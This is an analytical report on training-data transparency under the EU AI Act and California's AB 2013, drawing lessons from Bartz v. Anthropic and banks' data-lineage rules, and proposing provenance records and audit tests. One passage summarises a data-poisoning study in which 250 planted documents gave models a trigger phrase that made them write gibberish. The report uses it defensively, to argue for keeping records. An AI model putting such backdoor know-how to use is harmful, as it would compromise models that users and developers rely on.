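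To grade them, Blankvoort and colleagues divided the template into 242 small checks, with separate ones for the developer's name and its contact details, for example. Each check earned 1, 0.5 or 0, weighted by importance. Checks on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness counted towards a transparency score. Checks on accessibility and ease of comprehension counted towards a usefulness score, meant to show whether people could act on the information. The researchers skipped questions that did not apply to a model but treated optional fields as compulsory to reward developers who volunteered more.

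| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness | Main defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) | Some irrelevant information |
| Bielik v3, SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) | Sent readers to other papers for its list of public datasets |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) | No contact details for the company itself |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) | Left out a field on synthetic data; hard to save a copy |
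| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) | Missing sections, including the one on user data |

In the Phi-4 file, Microsoft answered one question about its data by saying that it follows the law on personal information. But Microsoft released Phi-4 before August 2025 and has until August 2027 to publish a proper summary, so the low score means that the document is poor, not that Microsoft breached the Act.

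The scores measure how well a developer filled in the form. Blankvoort and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they could not check whether the answers were true. One of them scored each summary and another reviewed the scores. This catches mistakes but doesn't show whether two people scoring separately would agree. They also acknowledge that they did not test their criteria with copyright holders or other intended readers.

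In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), the same three researchers conclude that if small teams can publish good summaries, rich companies certainly can. That is fair with regard to money and staff, but the small teams had less to describe. Apertus used only public datasets and Bria 3.2 only licensed images, according to Maynard, whereas OpenAI, Meta and xAI used all six types of source. The form is therefore harder for large developers to fill in, but that doesn't explain why they leave out domain names.

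### Grades and missing summaries since August

The leading developers published most of their summaries shortly before or after August 2, 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30. The law requires a summary by the day a new model reaches the EU market, so this one was months late.

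Blankvoort and Pandit's research group, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, has kept searching and grading. By August 7 it had found 39 summaries and thought 20 were missing. In early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries and 46 missing ones. The number of summaries had doubled, but the share missing remained about a third of the total that the Lab expected to find. These are some of the grades:

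| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus v1.5 (Swiss AI Initiative) | B+ | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (NVIDIA) | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

*Claude Opus 5* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab's assessment of that model, gives Anthropic 90% for transparency about how it processed the data, but only 36% for public datasets and 35% for private ones. On private datasets, Anthropic gets full marks for correctness but 27% for completeness. It had written that these datasets cover "diverse domains and content types", which is so general that it is unlikely to be inaccurate.

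In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab describes defects that recur across developers. Many summaries were hard to find. OpenAI's, for example, were on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. Google used one summary for a whole family of models, even where it had trained them differently. Microsoft wrote that it "may" filter illegal content in a certain way, leaving readers unsure whether it had. Mistral did not name its crawler, so website owners may not know which one to block.

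The Lab could find no summary for some models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. It believes the law already requires summaries for these models, but calls its analysis preliminary. It is unclear whether a developer has to write a new summary for each variant. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna, and the Lab notes that if OpenAI built Sol from Luna, it may not need a separate summary for Sol unless the two differ significantly. OpenAI has since stated that its GPT-6 Astra summary applies to all later releases in that model's lifecycle.

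Chinese developers started later. In August the Lab had found a summary from only one of them, MiniMax, but by December it had also graded ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. Maynard could not find a summary for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but points out that Moonshot needs one only if it has placed the model on the EU market.

### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models helps run, is voluntary and predates both laws. It scores developers on 100 questions about their data, computing power, models and users. Developers can submit their own answers, and the researchers decide which ones earn a point.

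The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. Training data was among the weakest areas. The researchers had added questions about how developers acquire data and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. Part of the fall may therefore reflect a harder test and a different group of companies.

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic a point for disclosing its crawler's name and how websites can opt out, citing the Claude 4 system card. The card describes the training data as a mix of public information from the internet, data from third parties and paid contractors, data from users who opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. Like the company's legal disclosures, it lists types of sources.

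### What the authorities have done

In January 2026, the European Commission was already questioning whether leading developers complied with EU transparency rules, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. Blankvoort and colleagues report that Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that month that they were still working out what the law required. The Commission could not penalise them until August.

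On August 24, three weeks after gaining that power, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers whose models pose systemic risks received extra questions. The Office also opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on the models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers under the Act, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

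The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, writes that the Office is now investigating compliance with the summary duty in particular. A request for information is a mild step. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that the Commission can also fine developers or restrict a model's access to the EU market if their answers are unsatisfactory.

In California, xAI's lawsuit has so far tested whether the state may demand these disclosures, not whether any developer's filing is good enough.

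### The law's wording and its purpose

Developers can point out that AB 2013 asks only for a "high-level summary" and that the EU template protects trade secrets. Blankvoort and colleagues believe that developers became more secretive to protect their lead and avoid liability. Naming a website could give its owner evidence for a lawsuit. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the Lab found no crawled domains listed in Anthropic's summary.

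Open Future (2024), a European research group that campaigns for open access to knowledge, replies that trade secrets should not be a "blanket justification" where people have legitimate reasons to know what is in the data. The critics have the stronger case on crawled domains, because the Commission took trade secrets into account when it designed the template and still asked for the domain names. Developers that name only types of site therefore do not meet the template's wording, even if they have good commercial reasons.

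Compliance with AB 2013 is harder to judge. OpenAI says something about every item, so it may have met the law's wording, depending on how much detail a court would expect about "sources or owners". Anthropic has a weaker case because it gives no date of first use. LawAI notes that both companies posted disclosures instead of suing. This counts against xAI's claim that compliance would expose its secrets, but only if disclosures this general are enough to comply.

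Even full compliance would only partly serve the laws' purposes. The European Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline". Open Future had proposed precise figures for the size and make-up of datasets, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* complains that the Commission settled for broad ranges. Maynard reports that 38 organisations of creators and rights holders consider the information not detailed enough for them to exercise their rights.

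Johnston suggests that AB 2013 may also have been meant to make developers find out what is in their own data. The filings give little sign that this has happened. When asked whether its datasets include aggregate consumer information, Anthropic replied that they may, if the sources do. It could have written that without checking, or it could have checked and decided not to share the result.

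## What does the banks' record predict for AI developers?

A vague training data summary may mean that a developer has poor records, or that it has good ones and prefers not to share them. Banks mostly had poor records. Frontier developers can probably trace their data more easily than banks could, since most of the technical problems that hindered banks affect them less. But they face fewer outside checks, and copyright suits give them a reason to publish little.

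### The causes, one by one

| Cause of the banks' trouble | For a frontier developer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Old systems | Weaker | Most developers are young companies with few products |
| Manual steps | Weaker | Programs do most of the processing, and a developer can save the code |
| Unclear ownership | Unknown | There is little public evidence of who answers for data inside these companies |
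| Constant change | Weaker | The data behind a finished model stays the same |
| Weak checks | Stronger | No supervisor inspects the data regularly |
| Invisible benefits | Weaker for the content of the data, unknown for its origin | Developers can measure how data affects a model, but a model can learn from text of unknown origin |
| Data from other companies | Stronger | Nearly all training data starts outside the developer, often with unclear rights |

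Anthropic was founded in January 2021, so it has no decades-old systems to connect. Google and Meta are older and have more old systems to connect, but they do not have to combine the accounting records of dozens of merged banks.

An engineer's decision to add or drop a group of documents is the closest equivalent to the analyst's spreadsheet in the Warsaw example. In its *Order on Fair Use* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes how Anthropic's engineers browsed books and their catalogue entries, copied the sets they thought best for training, and revised their choices over time. A program can save each new list of files, but the engineer's reason for the choice can still go unrecorded, as the analyst's did.

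Developers' biggest technical advantage over banks is that they can freeze a dataset, so the record of a finished model's data doesn't go out of date the way a bank's lineage record does when the bank's systems change. Developers can fingerprint each document with a hash function, a program that turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, and changing one letter almost certainly produces a different one. Each code takes up only 32 bytes.

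A fingerprint can only show that two documents match, so a developer could correctly fingerprint a blog's copy of a newspaper article and still record the wrong source. Developers also need a new record for each model, and Anthropic released eight versions of Claude between March 2023 and June 2025. The advantage of being able to freeze a dataset before training shrinks further when a model learns from text it generates during training, because the dataset isn't complete when training starts.

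The best public evidence on ownership comes from a lawsuit against Meta. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026), from a website that tracks AI copyright cases, describes an October 2026 order that Meta identify everyone who approved downloading certain pirated collections, including as part of a group. The order shows that outsiders could not tell who was responsible, but Meta may have known all along.

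AI developers face weaker checks than banks did, and banks made slow progress even though supervisors could inspect them on site and test them with urgent data requests. The AI Office can question developers but will not go through their data work by work. Copyright owners' experts sometimes do, but only at companies that have been sued, and mainly for the works in dispute.

The benefits of good records are easier for a developer to see. In its *Order on Class Certification* (2025), the same court lists why Anthropic wanted to identify the books it held:

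- Duplicates made its models memorise text and perform worse.
- It wanted to know how different kinds of book affected performance.
- Other parties sometimes asked it to remove particular collections.
- It needed to stop Claude from reproducing copyrighted text.
- Its models got worse when it stopped training on pirated books, so it needed to find replacements to buy.

AI developers get more direct evidence that data matters than most bank directors do. But they can remove duplicate texts without knowing who wrote them or how the company got them. Quality control therefore gives developers a strong reason to record what their data contains, but a weaker one to record its provenance.

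### What the court decided in Bartz v. Anthropic

In August 2024 three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic for copying their books. The case revealed far more about Anthropic's data than the company's public filings do, because US courts can make litigants hand over internal documents.

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. A co-founder downloaded the Books3 collection in early 2021 and at least five million copies from another pirate library, LibGen, that June. In July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from a third, PiLiMi. In 2024 it began buying millions of print books and scanning them instead.

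Judge Alsup ruled in June 2025 on whether this was fair use, the US legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission:

| What Anthropic did | Fair use? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copied books to train its models | Yes | The use was highly transformative, and the authors did not allege that Claude gave users copies of their books |
| Scanned print books it had bought | Yes | Each scan replaced a paper copy, which Anthropic discarded |
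| Kept pirated books in a permanent library | No | Anthropic had no right to the copies and kept them even if it decided not to train on them |

Whether Anthropic could keep a copy of a book in its library therefore depended on how the company had obtained that copy. A pirated copy and a bought one can have identical text, so a developer needs a provenance record to tell them apart.

The ruling comes from one trial court, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review it, so other courts may disagree. The Third Circuit, a different federal appeals court, has since ruled against a defunct legal research startup. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in generative AI cases soon.

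A larger decision is pending in Manhattan, where Judge Stein is hearing about a dozen suits against OpenAI, some of which also name Microsoft. The plaintiffs include the New York Times and the Authors Guild. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the parties asked the judge to decide the fair use question without a trial. By November 11 he had not ruled, but he had allowed outside groups and experts to file 56 briefs.

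### How the list of works came about

The authors suing Anthropic wanted to represent everyone whose books it had pirated. They needed a practical way to list the books and find the owners, which Anthropic argued would be a nightmare. In the class certification order, Judge Alsup rejected that argument for LibGen and PiLiMi but found identification too difficult for Books3, mainly because of differences in the records.

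While the LibGen books were downloading, Anthropic's co-founder separately downloaded the library's catalogue. Each row gave a book's title, author, edition, publisher, year, ISBN (the standard number for published books) and hash. The co-founder pointed out the ISBN and hash columns to colleagues. PiLiMi had a similar catalogue. The judge accepted that the authors' lawyers could build a list as follows:

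1. Take the titles, authors and identifiers from the catalogues.
2. Compare each downloaded file's hash with the one in the catalogue, to check that the download worked.
3. If the catalogue might have the wrong title, compare the text with a known copy of the book. The authors' expert did this by splitting both texts into sentences, dropping those under ten words, hashing the rest and counting the matches.
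4. Use the ISBN, or Amazon's equivalent, to find the book's US copyright registration, which names an author and an owner.
5. Leave out empty files and books with incomplete information.

Anthropic's expert found a list of user complaints about LibGen, with about one complaint for every 400 books. The judge took this to suggest an error rate below 1%. The expert would not say whether the true rate was higher, and the judge held that against Anthropic because the company had all the information.

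Books3 came without a catalogue. Its file names often gave a title and an author, but some were private abbreviations, such as "math" for a book with a 12-word title. Another 1,284 files were empty, and about 3,750 contained only part of a book. The judge refused to let the authors sue on behalf of everyone whose work was in the collection.

The parties agreed to settle in August 2025, and a new judge approved the settlement in July 2026. According to the court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each before costs. By April 2026, authors and publishers had claimed 440,490 of the works (91.3%). The administrator had gathered contact details from publishers, authors' groups, the Copyright Office and commercial databases, and had sent notices for 99.5% of the works that did not come back undelivered.

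The list has about one work for every 15 copies Anthropic downloaded. Some copies were duplicates, but Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) attributes most of the reduction to foreign works and books without a US registration. Owners of books not on the list keep their right to sue.

The results suggest that finding the owners of hundreds of thousands of works is feasible when each work has a standard identifier. The authors' lawyers warned in their *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) that matching by name or title alone would be "difficult, costly, and prone to error". Most web pages have no equivalent of an ISBN, so the regional newspaper's article might be as hard to identify as a Books3 file unless the developer kept the right web address.

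The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the original pirated files and any copies made from them, according to Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026). Investigators could later consult the list but could no longer check it against the files.

Anthropic told the court that none of its commercially released models had been trained on any part of LibGen or PiLiMi. The court quoted this as Anthropic's own claim. Judge Alsup had found that Anthropic trained some models on parts of both collections, so if the claim is right, those models had not been released commercially. In that case, Anthropic's California filing may not have needed to mention either collection. The claim does not cover Books3.

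### Do lawsuits encourage records or discourage them?

A detailed record of its data can expose an AI developer to expensive legal claims, which a bank rarely has to worry about when it traces a loan balance. The catalogues helped turn a suit over a handful of books into a settlement covering almost half a million, while the court certified no class for the badly labelled Books3 collection. A developer could conclude that it is safer not to know exactly what data it holds.

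Poor labels probably saved Anthropic less money than this suggests, because the three collections overlapped. An expert looked for 82 popular titles and found at least 65 of them in each collection. Many authors with books in Books3 could therefore claim through LibGen or PiLiMi.

Records from one case can also help plaintiffs in another. In September 2025 a judge ordered Anthropic to give music publishers the text and catalogue data of its LibGen and PiLiMi collections, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026). The publishers were looking for books that contained their songs.

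Courts do limit the evidence that plaintiffs can get from AI developers. Plaintiffs suing Meta asked for evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not parties to those cases, about downloads, licences and the book market. A judge denied the request in September 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026).

But poor records can hurt a developer too. Fair use is a defence, so Anthropic had to prove it. According to the fair use order, Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet showing the mix of data used for various models, then took it back. It also told the authors that it could not count all the copies it had made for training. Judge Alsup held these gaps against the company. He also declined to rule in its favour on copies that engineers made from the library for purposes other than training, because there was too little evidence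 about them.

A developer may also have to account for data it has deleted. Meta deleted nine terabytes of pirated material in July 2023, and the October 2026 order requires it to explain how it got that material and to account for works it downloaded but never used for training. US courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence after it has reason to expect a lawsuit, though the PayAuthors summary does not suggest that the judge found Meta had done so.

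Buying or licensing data gives a developer further reasons to keep records. Anthropic's purchasers built a database of the books they wanted, partly to avoid paying for the same book twice. A developer with a licence needs to know which works the licence covers and for how long.

The overall effect of keeping records probably depends on how the developer got its data. If it bought or licensed the material, its receipts are its best defence under the Bartz ruling. If it used a pirate library, a good list of what it took makes the developer easier to sue. Web pages fall between the two, since their addresses are easy to record but their owners' rights are often unclear.

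In all three cases, publishing a record is riskier than keeping one. An opponent usually needs a lawsuit and a judge's order to see an internal record, but a published one can help someone decide whether to sue. Lawsuits may therefore lead developers to keep better records of lawful data while publishing as little as they can. It is too early to confirm this, because the records in Bartz date from before any of these rulings.

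### Five predictions that could prove false

The first four predictions follow from what happened at the banks, and the fifth from how AI developers differ from banks. The cut-offs are rough, but they let readers tell later whether a prediction was wrong.

| Prediction | What would refute it | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Most summaries arrive on time, but the largest developers' summaries stay coarse. | Many developers publish late or not at all, or by the end of 2027 most of the largest ones list the top 10% of the domains they crawled. | Mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpacexAI supply no such list, but about a third of expected summaries were missing. |
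| 2. Developers' own accounts look better than what inspectors find. | Inspectors compare at least ten summaries with the underlying data and find no important omissions in most of them. | A hint from the Meta litigation |
| 3. Measured compliance falls when checks deepen. | Average scores hold steady or rise when someone first checks the same summaries against the data. | None that tests it directly |
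| 4. Developers report many gaps in their records for older models. | Fewer than a quarter of the summaries due in August 2027 claim that information is missing or too hard to retrieve. | None yet for older models |
| 5. Under a court order, developers can produce their training data within two years. | Several developers cannot find the data for released models, or need longer than two years. | One test has begun, at Midjourney |

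The first prediction is based on the banks' tendency to do better on their reports than on the data behind them. It has already proved partly wrong, because OpenAI and others published some summaries months late. Developers may publish more promptly now that the AI Office can fine them. If they also add the missing domain names, the comparison with banks will have been too pessimistic about how detailed the summaries would be.

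The second comes from the 2022 assessment, in which the Basel Committee found that banks tended to rate themselves more favourably than supervisors did. The nearest evidence for AI is a September 2026 hearing about magazines in Meta's training data. Meta had identified only nine issues from a 17-year period, although a single monthly magazine would publish 204 in that time. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, the judge said it "seems rather fanciful to me" that Meta had used only nine. The judge was doubting one answer in one lawsuit, and nobody had yet shown that the answer was wrong.

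The banks' ratings are mixed evidence for the third prediction. When checks became more thorough, the top banks lost their perfect scores, but average ratings rose. Stanford's transparency index doesn't settle it either, because its questions and the companies it covers changed at the same time. A fair test would score the same summaries twice on the same scale, once as written and once checked against the data.

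The fourth prediction is based on the banks' difficulty in documenting data they had handled for years. Developers may also leave out information they cannot find for these older models, with little consequence if they can justify the gap. SpacexAI's note that some collection dates are "not known" also supports this prediction, although it concerns a newer model. However, a developer could claim that information is hard to retrieve when it prefers not to publish it, so many claimed gaps would be weaker evidence of poor records than they appear.

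The fifth prediction tests whether developers have the technical advantages listed above. Film studios including Disney and Universal are suing Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Both sides agreed on a procedure for handing over its training data, and a judge approved it in September 2026. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that Midjourney must copy all the image and video data behind versions 4 to 8 of its models into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. If it can do so quickly, it has kept the data for at least five generations of models, though it may still not know where each image came from.

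If the first and fifth predictions both hold, developers' summaries are vague mostly by choice. If developers cannot produce their data even under a court order, they are more like banks than the table of causes suggests.

### Does the comparison mislead?

Critics of the comparison could argue that a bank has to trace figures that change every day, while an AI developer only has to describe a dataset it has finished assembling. In that respect, the developer's task is closer to the FDIC's narrow deposit rule than to BCBS 239.

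Another difference is that a bank and its supervisor both gain if the bank knows how much it could lose, whereas a developer and a copyright owner may have opposing interests. On this view, banks fell short because the work was hard and they neglected it, but developers publish little because it suits them, so ten years of bank ratings would be a poor guide to what AI developers will do.

The banks' slow progress is a bad guide to how long AI developers should take to produce a better summary of their training data. Anthropic had catalogues and hashes for millions of books, and its engineers could search them. A developer that can rank its crawled domains could probably publish the list within weeks.

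However, keeping a dataset is easier than knowing where everything in it came from. Freezing a dataset does not fill in a missing source record or correct a wrong licence. A bank can often go back to its own loan contract, but a developer that discovers such faults years later may find that the original page has changed or gone.

If developers are vague about their training data by choice, the banks' experience of enforcement is more relevant. Euro-area banks responded quickly to the ECB's binding deadlines on climate risk. Developers have fewer old systems to replace, so a credible penalty should change their behavior faster than it would change banks'.

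The first two predictions can also fairly be criticized as too easy. Companies in many industries describe their own compliance generously, and someone who had read only the conflict minerals filings could have guessed that AI developers would publish summaries that reveal little. The third prediction draws more on the banks' record, because supervisors rated many of the same banks on the same four-point scale for years while making their own checks more demanding. Few other tracing mandates have produced a comparable series of ratings.

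Predicting how AI developers will do is hard mainly because the bank ratings cannot show which cause mattered most. Developers should do much better than banks if the main cause was old systems, but if it was weak enforcement, they may disclose just as poorly until someone penalises them. The banks' record, including Citigroup's, suggests that both mattered. Developers' results could help separate the two explanations, since most developers have modern systems but have so far faced little enforcement.

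## What kind of provenance rule would work better?

A better rule would start from the questions that people want training data records to answer. Four come up often, and each needs a different kind of record:

| Question | Who needs the answer | What the developer has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model train on this work? | Authors, publishers and people whose personal data is online | A fingerprint of each document, the addresses of all its copies, and the models trained on it |
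| Can the developer remove this source? | Anyone who withdraws consent or a licence | The source of each document, including documents inside downloaded datasets |
| Did test questions leak into training? | Customers and safety evaluators | The text itself, in a form that a program can search |
| Could someone have planted harmful data? | The developer's security staff and regulators | The source of every document, however small the source, and the date of copying |

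Much of today's summaries consists of size ranges and content types, which don't help answer any of these questions. Developers could fairly object to filling in any field that no one can act on.

### What the records are for

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a model trained on one particular work. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* by repeating a late stage of training for a small OLMo 2 model. They added one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. They then compared the result with the Allen Institute's own model, which had seen the same data without the additions. Even with a better comparison than any outsider would have, their main test identified only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once, at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unused ones.

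Whole collections were much easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs, the researchers had an 80% chance of showing that the model had trained on a collection. They needed 87 pairs for the same chance when they compared the model with an earlier version that anyone can download. A newspaper with thousands of articles might therefore be able to find out by testing the model, but someone who wrote a single essay has to rely on the developer's records. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) points out that failing to detect a work is no evidence that the developer left it out of the training data.

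To remove a source, a developer has to know which records came from it. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) tested this on 10,000 training records made from Chinese Wikipedia pages. One contributor had worked on 99 of them. A developer that knew only that this person's work was somewhere in the dataset would have to delete all 10,000 records, 101 times as many as necessary. For a bot that had edited 79.5% of the pages, deleting everything would remove only 1.3 times as many as necessary, so detailed records matter most to small contributors.

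Deleting records does not change a model that has already trained on them. Xue also tried "unlearning", which adjusts a finished model to suppress chosen data. After one method, the model could still complete 50% to 88% of the answers the method was meant to suppress, compared with 76% before. A rule can therefore guarantee removal from the next model much more safely than from the current one.

Leaked test questions can change which model looks best. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four models a few solved examples from a test and let them keep writing. It counted a leak only when a model wrote out another question from the same test, word for word, with its reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, while a DeepSeek model reproduced 9%. Marking every leaked question wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 tests from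 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last.

A developer can look for such leaks by searching its training text, but outsiders cannot do this when the text is secret. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a French-English model, reports a search of open datasets in which formatting differences hid some copies and some matches were false alarms.

The risk of planted data is the best argument for keeping a record of every document. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 planted documents, but not 100, were enough to make every model trained in the study, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, write gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A rule that covers only large sources would miss an attack of this size.

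Once someone finds a harmful document, they can use provenance records to identify which models trained on it and what else came from the same source, but the records cannot show that a document is harmful.

### Recording origin at collection

Xue's system adds one instruction where a developer's software saves each training record. The instruction computes a fingerprint of the record and links it to the record's source, licence and authors. A separate index notes how many tokens each document contributed, so the link is kept when the software packs documents together for training.

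This slowed the processing of up to 219,555 Wikipedia pages by 1.3–4.0% in Hugging Face's software and 2.1–19.0% in Datatrove. It slowed Datatrove by as much as 41% on files of Linux source code, because those files are quicker to process and the extra step took up a larger share of the time. Storage for the Wikipedia data grew by 23–33%. Finding all of one author's text took less than a tenth of a second.

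Wikipedia is a favourable case because it lists every page's editors. The system only passes on the authorship information that a source provides, so it cannot identify the author of an unsigned web page. It also cannot add information about origins to an existing dataset. A rule should therefore apply to data collected after a fixed date and let developers report gaps in older data. Delaying the rule would make the problem worse, because every crawl without records creates more data that nobody can trace later.

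Recording origins can threaten privacy. Xue's records include names and email addresses, which someone could use to target contributors. Xue suggests keeping those details in a separate encrypted file and leaving only a fingerprint in the main record. This gives limited protection, because anyone with a list of likely names and email addresses can compute the same fingerprints and look for matches. For most web pages, a rule could require only the URL and date, which would be enough to answer most questions without creating a register of authors.

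### Full lineage only for critical data

An AI rule could use the ECB's narrower scope and set two levels of detail. Every document would get a small, basic record of its address, date, fingerprint and dataset. Only critical data would need full lineage that records every change and the reason for it.

Critical data should include the post-training data, which is much smaller than the web data and directly shapes how the model responds to requests. Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted examples, not their share of the data, determined whether an attack succeeded at this stage too. The category could also cover licensed material and any documents the developer repeats many times. When Banaei and colleagues inserted research papers repeatedly, the effect on the model grew almost in proportion to the number of repetitions.

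The regulator should write the list of critical data, because developers would have a reason to keep it short. Some banks used similar freedom to leave out subsidiaries that met their own criteria for inclusion.

A two-level rule would also be easier on small developers. A team that downloads a public dataset could record its version and fingerprint, and rely on the publisher for the rest. If the publisher kept no records, the records would go back no further than the download, so the rule would work best if it also covered widely used datasets. Developers that publish their full training data should have little more to do, since anyone can search it.

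### A retrieval test with 50 domains

A regulator could test AI developers with a version of the ECB's fire drill. For example, it could name 50 web domains on Monday morning. By Wednesday morning, the developer would have to list every document from those domains that it kept for training a particular model, with each document's address, fingerprint and the date it was copied.

The regulator picks 50 sites: 20 large ones, 20 small ones, five that had blocked the developer's crawler, and five whose owners have agreed to share their server logs. The developer lists 400,000 documents from 41 of the sites and reports that it kept nothing from the other nine.

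Checking that the listed documents are real is fairly easy. The regulator picks 300 at random, asks for the text, recomputes the fingerprints and compares the text with copies in a public web archive. Finding documents that the developer left off the list is harder. The regulator needs to obtain pages from the 50 domains independently and search the training data for their text, preferably on the developer's premises. Any match missing from the list is an omission.

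If the developer omitted a share *q* of its documents, and the regulator checks *n* randomly chosen documents that were in the training data, the chance of finding at least one omission is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| Share omitted | Documents checked | Chance of finding an omission |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95% |
| 1% | 60 | 45% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |

The regulator would have to start with many more than 300 pages, because most crawled pages never reach training. Only about 4% of the documents in Olmo 3's original pool survived filtering and the removal of duplicates. At that rate, the regulator would need about 7,500 pages to find 300 that the developer had kept.

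For the nine domains with no documents, server logs can show whether the crawler visited, and the developer's filtering records should show why it rejected the pages. The regulator could also test the model itself using the method of Banaei and colleagues, which would require similar pages that the developer definitely had not used and a closely related model for comparison. Their results come from a model with 1 billion parameters, so the method may work differently on a frontier model.

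A developer could try to game the test in several ways:

| Trick | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Search a cleaned-up copy of the dataset instead of the one used in training | Require the developer to deposit a fingerprint of the whole dataset before training |
| Leave out articles that survived only as copies on other sites | Search by text as well as by address, and count missing copies as omissions |
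| List every page the crawler ever visited, so that nothing is missing | Count pages that never reached training as errors |
| Have another model rewrite the articles | Require the source text and the model's name for all synthetic data, though undeclared rewriting could still escape |

Practising for the test would be legitimate. The Basel Committee reported in 2023 that some banks had found regular fire drills useful for learning to balance speed, accuracy and completeness. There is otherwise little evidence that such tests improve data. The ECB's drill exposed delays but did not show that banks fixed them, and the FDIC keeps the results of its deposit tests confidential.

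Two days should be enough for a developer with a searchable index, because the Allen Institute's tool can find matching passages in seconds. Regulators could allow two weeks in the first year and shorten the deadline later. For a small developer that trained only on public datasets, the regulator could run most of the search itself.

Trade secrecy is a weaker objection here than to public summaries. The regulator would choose 50 domains, see one answer about them, and publish only a score. Rivals would learn how well a developer keeps records without learning what it trained on.

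### Fingerprints and proofs

The deposited fingerprint in the table is a cryptographic commitment, which Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe as locking a large piece of data into a short fingerprint. After making it, the developer cannot change the data without detection. A common method works like this:

1. A program computes a fingerprint of each document together with its details. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), those details are the source, the licence and a fingerprint of the processing steps.
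2. The program joins the fingerprints in pairs and computes a new fingerprint for each pair. It repeats this until only one is left, called the root. For Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents, this would take 34 rounds.
3. The developer gives the 32-byte root to the regulator before training begins.
4. When the regulator later asks about a document, the developer supplies it with the 34 neighbouring fingerprints on its path to the root, about one kilobyte in total. The regulator recalculates the root. If it matches, the document was in the committed dataset.

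If the developer sorts the documents by domain before computing the root, it can also show that a list is complete. It reveals all the entries for the newspaper's domain, plus the entries just before and after them, so the regulator can see that nothing is missing in between. An auditor would first have to confirm that the whole dataset is sorted this way.

So far, the regulator knows what data the developer committed to, but not whether the developer trained on it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to test this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). Developers normally shuffle their data using a random number. In this scheme, they calculate that number from the fingerprints of all the documents, so changing one document changes the entire order. The developer also hands over copies of the model saved during training. Models briefly fit the data they have just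 seen better than other data, so the verifier can check whether each saved copy shows this better fit on the documents the developer says it had just seen.

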